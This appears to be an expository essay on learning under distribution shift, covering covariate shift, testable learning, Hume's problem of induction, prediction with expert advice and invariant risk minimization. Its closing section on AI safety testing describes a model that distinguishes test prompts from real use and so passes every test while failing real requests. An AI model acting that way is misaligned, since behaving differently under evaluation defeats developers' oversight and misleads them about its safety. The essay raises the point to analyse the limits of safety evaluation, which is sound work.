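Covariate shift does not assume that labels change smoothly from one input to the next. The example looks contrived because we add that assumption when we expect a papaya with reading 501 to taste like one with reading 500. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that the problem is realistic. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, as with photographs or e-mails, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. Any labels the learner might see are then consistent with covariate shift.

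### When the source covers the target

A guarantee is possible under covariate shift if the source produces every kind of target input often enough. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) shows that, under covariate shift, a rule's target error is at most w times its source error if no set of inputs is more than w times as likely in the target as in the source. This bound is exact in the earlier example of the two farms. The small farm supplied 10% of the source and all of the target, so w is 10, and the error rose from 5% to 50%.

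If the class contains the true labelling rule, more data can make up for the factor w. To guarantee a target error below 5% with w = 10, the learner needs a source error below 0.5%. For a class of a million rules, that takes about 3,400 examples, compared with 340 for a source error below 5%. If even the best rule errs on 5% of source cases, no amount of source data brings the bound on target error below 50%.

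*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that a learner can need a very large sample even when no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source and a rule that gives every input the same label is perfect on the target. Its example splits a large finite set of inputs into two halves at random and labels one half 0 and the other 1. The source draws from both halves and the target from only one. The learner can discover which label is right for the target only when an unlabelled target input matches a labelled source input. With a trillion possible inputs, no learner with fewer than about 890,000 source and target examples combined can guarantee a target error below 5% with 95% confidence. Pagnoni and colleagues reply that this task is hard even without a shift, because the labels follow no pattern and the learner can only memorize them. The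 example is consistent with the positive result above, which requires a learnable class with a rule that fits both the source and the target. In the example, the constant rule that fits the target is wrong on half the source.

The usual method for covariate shift is to weight each source example by its input's probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. In the farm example, the small farm's fruit gets a weight of 10 and the large farm's a weight of 0, so only about 100 of 1,000 papayas from the old market would count. With enough data, the weighted training error approaches the target error. However, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that these estimates vary a lot from sample to sample and that the method does not work where the source fails to cover the target.

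Reweighting also depends on the covariate shift assumption holding. In an example adapted from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, the first market sells fruit of every softness from 0 to 1. Fruit is tasty below 0.1, bad between 0.1 and 0.3, and tasty above 0.3. The second market sells only fruit below 0.1. The learner chooses a threshold and labels fruit above it tasty. Without reweighting, the best threshold is 0.3, which mislabels 10% of the first market's fruit and labels all of the second market's fruit bad. With reweighting, only fruit below 0.1 counts, so the learner chooses a threshold of 0 and labels all of it tasty.

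If taste depends on the same features in the same way at both markets, reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero. But if the second market sells a different variety that is bad when hard, reweighting raises the error from zero to 100%. The visitor has the same data in both cases. Reweighting removes the bound's divergence term in both, but in the second it also raises λ from 0.1 to 1. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) warns that λ can increase by an arbitrary amount in this way, and that the learner cannot observe it.

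Another way to reduce the divergence is to train a neural network to represent source and target inputs so that they look alike. This can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose that the true threshold in the original two markets is 0.5, and that the network subtracts 0.5 from every softness reading above 0.5. The source and target representations then match perfectly, and "never tasty" still has no source error, but every target prediction is wrong and λ rises from 0 to 1. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample of this kind, which shows that matched representations and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error.

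### Learners that may refuse

A learner could also decline to answer when the target looks too different. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) made this precise in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either returns a rule or rejects the target. In the simplest setting, where one rule in the class fits both distributions perfectly, it has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

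- **Soundness:** if it returns a rule, the rule's target error is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it returns a rule.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always refusing. The definition makes no assumption about the target inputs, but the efficient algorithms need the source inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

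One method checks whether the target inputs fall where the source data do not determine the label. For thresholds, the true t must lie between the softest papaya known to be bad and the hardest known to be tasty. The learner counts how many target papayas lie in that interval and rejects if there are too many. In the opening example, the visitor knows only that fruit up to about 0.5 is bad, so all the target fruit lies in the uncertain interval and the learner rejects. If the second market sold only fruit between 0.2 and 0.4, the learner would accept and make no errors. The three-term bound would be 60% in that case, because it includes the whole difference between the markets, even the part that causes no errors.

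A more general method compares moments, which are averages of the features and of their products. The learner rejects if the target's moments, up to some degree, differ from the source's. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. So if the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target.

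Such tests can take far less computation than estimating the divergence. All known algorithms for estimating it take exponential time even when the rules are flat boundaries, whereas Klivans and colleagues handle flat boundaries through the origin in polynomial time. They also proved that for some other classes, such as convex sets, learning with the option to refuse a target distribution takes much longer than ordinary learning. Another approach, PQ learning, refuses individual cases instead of a whole target distribution. A clinic could use such a model for most patients and send the unfamiliar ones to a doctor. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, however, that the original PQ learning algorithm depends on finding the rule with the lowest training error, which is often hard to compute.

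When no rule fits both distributions perfectly, soundness has to be weaker. Klivans and colleagues guarantee a target error of at most a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, and prove that no learner of this kind can avoid a term proportional to λ. This is because the learner cannot detect changes in the labels. In the flipped-label example, the two markets have identical inputs, so completeness requires the learner to accept even though every label has changed.

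The form of the guarantee that later work adopted was λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any rule in the class. Stavropoulos removes opt. The new method looks for a rule h that satisfies, for *every* rule f in the class,

P_T(h ≠ f) ≤ ε_S(f) + ε.

In other words, h may disagree with f on the target only about as often as f errs on the source. The learner can check this without target labels. Applying it to the rule h* that achieves λ gives

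ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + ε = λ + ε.

With no shift, λ is twice opt. If the best rule errs on 5% of cases, the old guarantee is 15% plus ε and the new one is 10% plus ε. The guarantee in ordinary learning theory is 5% plus ε, and Stavropoulos shows that without a shift, an efficient learner of the new kind can be converted into one that gets arbitrarily close to the best rule. With a shift, λ stays in the guarantee. Stavropoulos's method helps a learner make better use of its data, but the data still contain no information about λ.

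### Test sets rebuilt by the original procedure

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution can produce a shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, the two collections from the random-label experiments. They drew the new photographs from the original sources, kept to a similar period for ImageNet, and followed the original labelling instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research, none of which had seen the new photographs.

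| Collection | Model | Original test accuracy | New test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Among models from 2018 or earlier, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress at the time.

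Sampling error was only about one percentage point, so chance could not explain the drops. Another possible cause was that researchers had tuned their models on the old test sets for years, which breaks the held-out guarantee. If tuning were the cause, the newest models, which had the most opportunity for it, should have gained little on the new photographs. Instead, the ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

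Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. The best ImageNet model's original accuracy had a 95% confidence interval of 82.5% to 83.2%, but the interval applied only to the distribution that the old test set was drawn from. A small difference in how people selected pictures put the new accuracy more than ten points below that interval.

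## Why out-of-distribution research still faces Hume's problem

All these results concern a step from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume asked what could justify this step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume held that it relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and that there are only two ways to argue for this principle. Pure reasoning cannot establish it, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it. For example, the fact that bread has nourished people so far is a reason to trust the next loaf only if future bread is like past bread. Hume did not expect people to stop making such inferences, and attributed them to habit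 rather than reason. The Humean gap is this step from observed to unobserved cases, which the observations alone cannot justify.

The i.i.d. assumption is a precise form of Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past. Hume's principle leaves open which respects matter, and it cannot mean all of them, since no two papayas are quite alike. The i.i.d. assumption specifies that every combination of input and label keeps the same probability. Individual papayas can then differ and a sample can mislead, but a mathematician can calculate how likely it is to mislead badly. Both parts of Hume's argument still apply. The next papaya could, without contradiction, come from a different distribution. Past data cannot rule this out, because they are evidence about the next case only if it resembles them.

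### No free lunch, even with i.i.d. data

Accepting the i.i.d. assumption does not close the gap completely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. If the kind determines whether a bowl is tasty, someone who has tried six kinds has two left, and these could have any of four combinations of labels. Any prediction for the two kinds is entirely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and entirely wrong in one, so its average error is one half.

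This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Drawing examples independently from one distribution doesn't help a learner label kinds of examples missing from the sample. With eight kinds of oatmeal, a large sample would include all the common ones, as in Valiant's urn. But photographs almost never repeat, so nearly every new one is of a kind the learner hasn't seen. The learner can favor one label over another for such a photograph only if it has an inductive bias, such as a restricted hypothesis class.

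Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this because the average gives every possible labelling the same weight, which amounts to assuming that observed cases carry no information about unobserved ones. Learning would then be impossible. They accept a weaker theorem that needs no weights, namely that for every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The argument with 2m shattered points, which showed that learnable classes must have finite VC dimension, proves a version of this theorem.

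They defend learning theory by arguing that many standard algorithms use more than data. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), for example, takes a sample and a hypothesis class, and returns the rule in the class with the fewest training errors. If the class has finite VC dimension and there are enough i.i.d. examples, that rule is probably close to the best in the class. An algorithm that returned the rule with the *most* training errors would get equally close to the worst. So ERM is better justified than this alternative for any such class and any distribution. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes this as a model-relative justification, and denies that any choice of class has an absolute justification.

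The user still has to defend the hypothesis class, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the guarantees for empirical risk minimization also depend on the i.i.d. assumption or something close to it. They consider the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that Hume made a logical slip. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. A learner can therefore defend a specific claim, about papayas for example, without defending the uniformity of nature. But the evidence for that claim will be earlier observations, which support it only under further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems do not make Hume's problem deeper, and that the model-relative guarantees do not solve it.

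### The dispute over whether the theory answers Hume

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni were more hopeful in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). They treated ERM as a form of ordinary induction, in which people choose the hypothesis that has worked best so far, and offered the VC theorem as an account of when this is reliable. *Statistical Learning Theory as a Framework for the Philosophy of Induction* (2011) contrasts statistical learning theory with approaches that start from a person's own initial probabilities. Learning theorists instead assume an objective but unknown distribution and study what they can prove about methods for dealing with it.

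In *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (2009) doubts that many applications satisfy the i.i.d. assumption. He recalls that the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz in 1703 about estimating probabilities from records of deaths. Leibniz replied that new diseases appear, and that no number of observed deaths limits how nature may vary in the future. Shafer adds that the standard data sets of machine learning mostly fail tests of exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which the order of the examples does not affect their probability. Researchers therefore shuffle the data before applying methods that assume exchangeability.

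Shafer argues that these methods succeed because they need only a stable relation between the features and the label, not a stable distribution. This is the covariate shift assumption again, and it may well explain many successes. But it is also a uniformity assumption, and by itself it does not guarantee a low target error.

Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, reply that the i.i.d. assumption is reasonable for some real tasks, such as reading handwritten zip codes, and that statistical learning theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. They were interested in what the theory can prove about induction *a priori*, and never meant it as a complete theory of induction.

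Slow change does limit how much a rule's error can grow. If the source and target distributions differ in only 1% of their probability, no rule's error can change by more than 1 percentage point. But the assumption that change will be slow is itself a claim about the future, so Leibniz's objection applies to it too. Harman and Kulkarni have an answer if the problem of induction asks what one can prove about inductive methods under stated conditions, but Hume asked what entitles anyone to believe that the conditions hold.

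*A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction* (Kino Zhao, 2018) raises a different difficulty. The VC theorem applies only to classes with finite VC dimension, and Zhao proves that no algorithm can decide, for every class that a formula of arithmetic can define, whether its VC dimension is finite. The proof turns any computer program into a formula whose class has finite VC dimension if and only if the program halts on only finitely many inputs. No algorithm can determine this for all programs, even if it may revise its answer any finite number of times.

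This result rules out a general test, but it matters little in practice because people who train a model choose the class themselves, and Zhao acknowledges that they can usually tell whether a particular class qualifies. The result also has little to do with Hume's problem, since someone who could compute every VC dimension would still not know whether the next papaya will come from the same market.

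### Prediction with expert advice

A better candidate for an answer to Hume is prediction with expert advice, a part of learning theory that assumes no probability distribution over outcomes. For example, each day a forecaster hears N experts predict rain or no rain, makes a prediction, and then learns whether it rained. The experts can be people, programs or fixed rules. The forecaster tries to make only a few more mistakes than the best expert, without knowing in advance which one that will be.

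In the standard method, every expert starts with weight 1, and each mistake multiplies the expert's weight by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. The forecaster follows one expert a day, picked at random with probability proportional to weight. If wrong experts hold a share q of the weight on some day, then q is also the forecaster's chance of a mistake. An inequality of Hoeffding's shows that the total weight is then multiplied by at most exp(−ηq + η²/8). After T days, with M for the forecaster's expected number of mistakes, the total is at most N exp(−ηM + η²T/8). It is also at least e^(−ηL), the weight of the best expert, who has made L mistakes. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

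M − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest for η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals

√((T/2) ln N).

With 10 experts and 10,000 days, this is about 107 extra mistakes, so the forecaster's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best expert's by at most about 1% of the days. This holds for any weather pattern, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the method but cannot foresee the random picks.

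However, the bound only compares the forecaster with the experts, and all the experts may do badly. Suppose one expert is right on each of the first 5,000 days and wrong on each of the next 5,000, and a second expert does the reverse. The forecaster makes about 30 mistakes in the first half while learning to trust the first expert, and about 4,970 in the second, because the first expert's lead takes that long to disappear. Each expert also makes 5,000 mistakes, so the bound holds even though the forecaster was wrong on almost every day of the second half.

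The method also requires the true outcome after every round. If the outcomes stop arriving, the weights no longer change, and the forecaster has no guarantee for later rounds.

Shafer describes a related method, defensive forecasting, which gives a probability of rain each day. A gambler tests the forecasts by betting against them, and getting rich would show that they are bad. If the size of the bet varies continuously with the announced probability, the forecaster can announce a probability at which the gambler would bet nothing, if there is one. If there is none, the gambler would bet the same way at every probability. The forecaster then announces 100% if the gambler bets on rain, or 0% if the gambler bets against it, and the bet cannot make money. The forecasts therefore pass the test whatever the weather.

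Shafer concludes that good prediction does not require a background distribution, but depends crucially on whether the forecaster learns each outcome before the next prediction. This is an advance on the i.i.d. guarantees, but it does not cover a rule that someone trains once and then uses where nobody checks the answers.

### Invariant risk minimization

Without feedback from the target, a learner needs something that stays the same when the distribution changes. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to find it by comparing data from several sources, which they call environments. In their example, a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so it learns to recognize the background and fails on cows at the beach. But if 80% of cows stand on grass in one country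 and 90% in another, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling data is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and shuffling the pictures from the two countries together would hide this difference.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the method solves

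minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every training environment.

The same classifier must be the best one for the chosen features in every training environment. This problem is hard to solve, so the practical version minimizes the total loss plus a penalty that grows if rescaling the predictor's output would lower the loss in any single environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. The label is 0 for digits up to 4 and 1 for the rest, except that a random 25% of labels are wrong. A rule that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be right 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

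| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came close to the accuracy of the network trained without colour, even though nothing marked colour as unreliable. But the experimenters had chosen to reverse the relation between colour and label in the test environment. Had they reversed the relation between shape and label instead, the training data would have been the same, and a rule based on shape would have been right only 25% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the label depends on its direct causes in the same way on average in every environment.

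Even if that assumption holds, IRM may not find the right features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation varies for d others, called environmental features. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments. When the observations are a linear function of the features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if E is greater than d, except in degenerate cases. If E is d or less and the environments' averages are linearly independent, the lowest-loss solution uses environmental features.

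Suppose that each picture has a score for grass and a score for bright light. Cows average 2 for grass and 1 for light in one country, and 1 and 2 in another, while camels average the negatives of these scores. If the scores are equally noisy everywhere, their sum averages 3 for cows in both countries, so it looks as stable as the animal's shape. In a third country, where cows average −1 and −2, a classifier that relied on the sum would tend to mistake cows for camels. Training data from that country would have revealed the problem, but pictures with thousands of such features could require data from thousands of environments.

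For nonlinear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores environmental features on inputs near the training data and uses them elsewhere. With 1,000 environmental features, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training case in 30 trillion. Yet in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like an ERM predictor, and if the environmental correlations reverse there, it can be wrong nearly every time. The theorem shows that this predictor incurs almost no IRM penalty, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant rule even in simple problems modelled on Coloured MNIST.

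### DomainBed and the choice of what stays the same

Two of Arjovsky's colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020), built a benchmark called DomainBed to compare IRM with eight other algorithms, including ERM. It uses seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the others, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

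They concluded that a carefully implemented ERM, which simply pools the training domains, matched or beat the state of the art of 2020. On four collections they also compared it with the best results in earlier papers:

| Collection | Best earlier average | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

These leads do not show that ERM is a better principle. For the last three collections, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used data augmentation and a larger network than most earlier work. But they gave all nine algorithms in their own comparison the same advantages, which suggests that some of the progress earlier papers reported came from networks and tuning rather than the search for invariance.

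Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also noticed that even choosing an algorithm's settings requires an assumption about the target. Researchers who test the settings on fresh data from the training domains assume that the new domain will resemble them. Those who leave out one training domain at a time assume that all the domains come from a common distribution over domains, which is much like the i.i.d. assumption with domains in place of examples.

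The sample of environments is usually tiny. Suppose a diagnostic model works in six hospitals drawn independently from all those that might use it. If it failed in 39% of hospitals, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all six tests. So the six successes show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails in fewer than about 39% of hospitals, even if each test involved a million patients.

Research on distribution shift thus replaces the assumption that the distribution of examples stays the same with the assumption that something else does. Work on covariate shift assumes a fixed relation between input and label, IRM assumes a fixed relation between certain features and the label, and leave-one-out testing assumes a fixed population of domains. These assumptions can be far more plausible than the i.i.d. assumption. A radiologist may know that scanners differ between hospitals but that tumours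 look much the same, and so have good reason to trust a rule based on a tumour's shape. However, that knowledge comes from other observations, and agreement among any number of past environments does not prove that the next one will agree.

### Safety tests of AI models

The same limit applies when a developer tests an AI model for dangerous behaviour before release. If 3,000 independent test prompts produce no dangerous answers, the held-out guarantee puts the rate of such answers below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, for prompts drawn in the same way as the tests. At a million requests a day, a rate below 0.1% could still mean almost 1,000 dangerous answers daily. If 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests never include, the model could answer all of them dangerously, and the upper bound on the overall rate rises to about 1.1%.

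The guarantee is weakest if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose that every test prompt has some feature that real requests lack, such as an invented company name, and that the model's behaviour depends on it. The tests and the real requests then don't overlap, like the two markets for hard and soft papayas, so the model could pass every test, however many there are, and still fail every real request. Training could produce this dependence by accident, without any deception by the model. More realistic tests make such a difference less likely, but passing them cannot rule it out.

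Monitoring the model after release provides some of the feedback that prediction with expert advice requires. The developer can correct the model after a failure, as long as somebody notices the failure and it has not already done irreversible harm.
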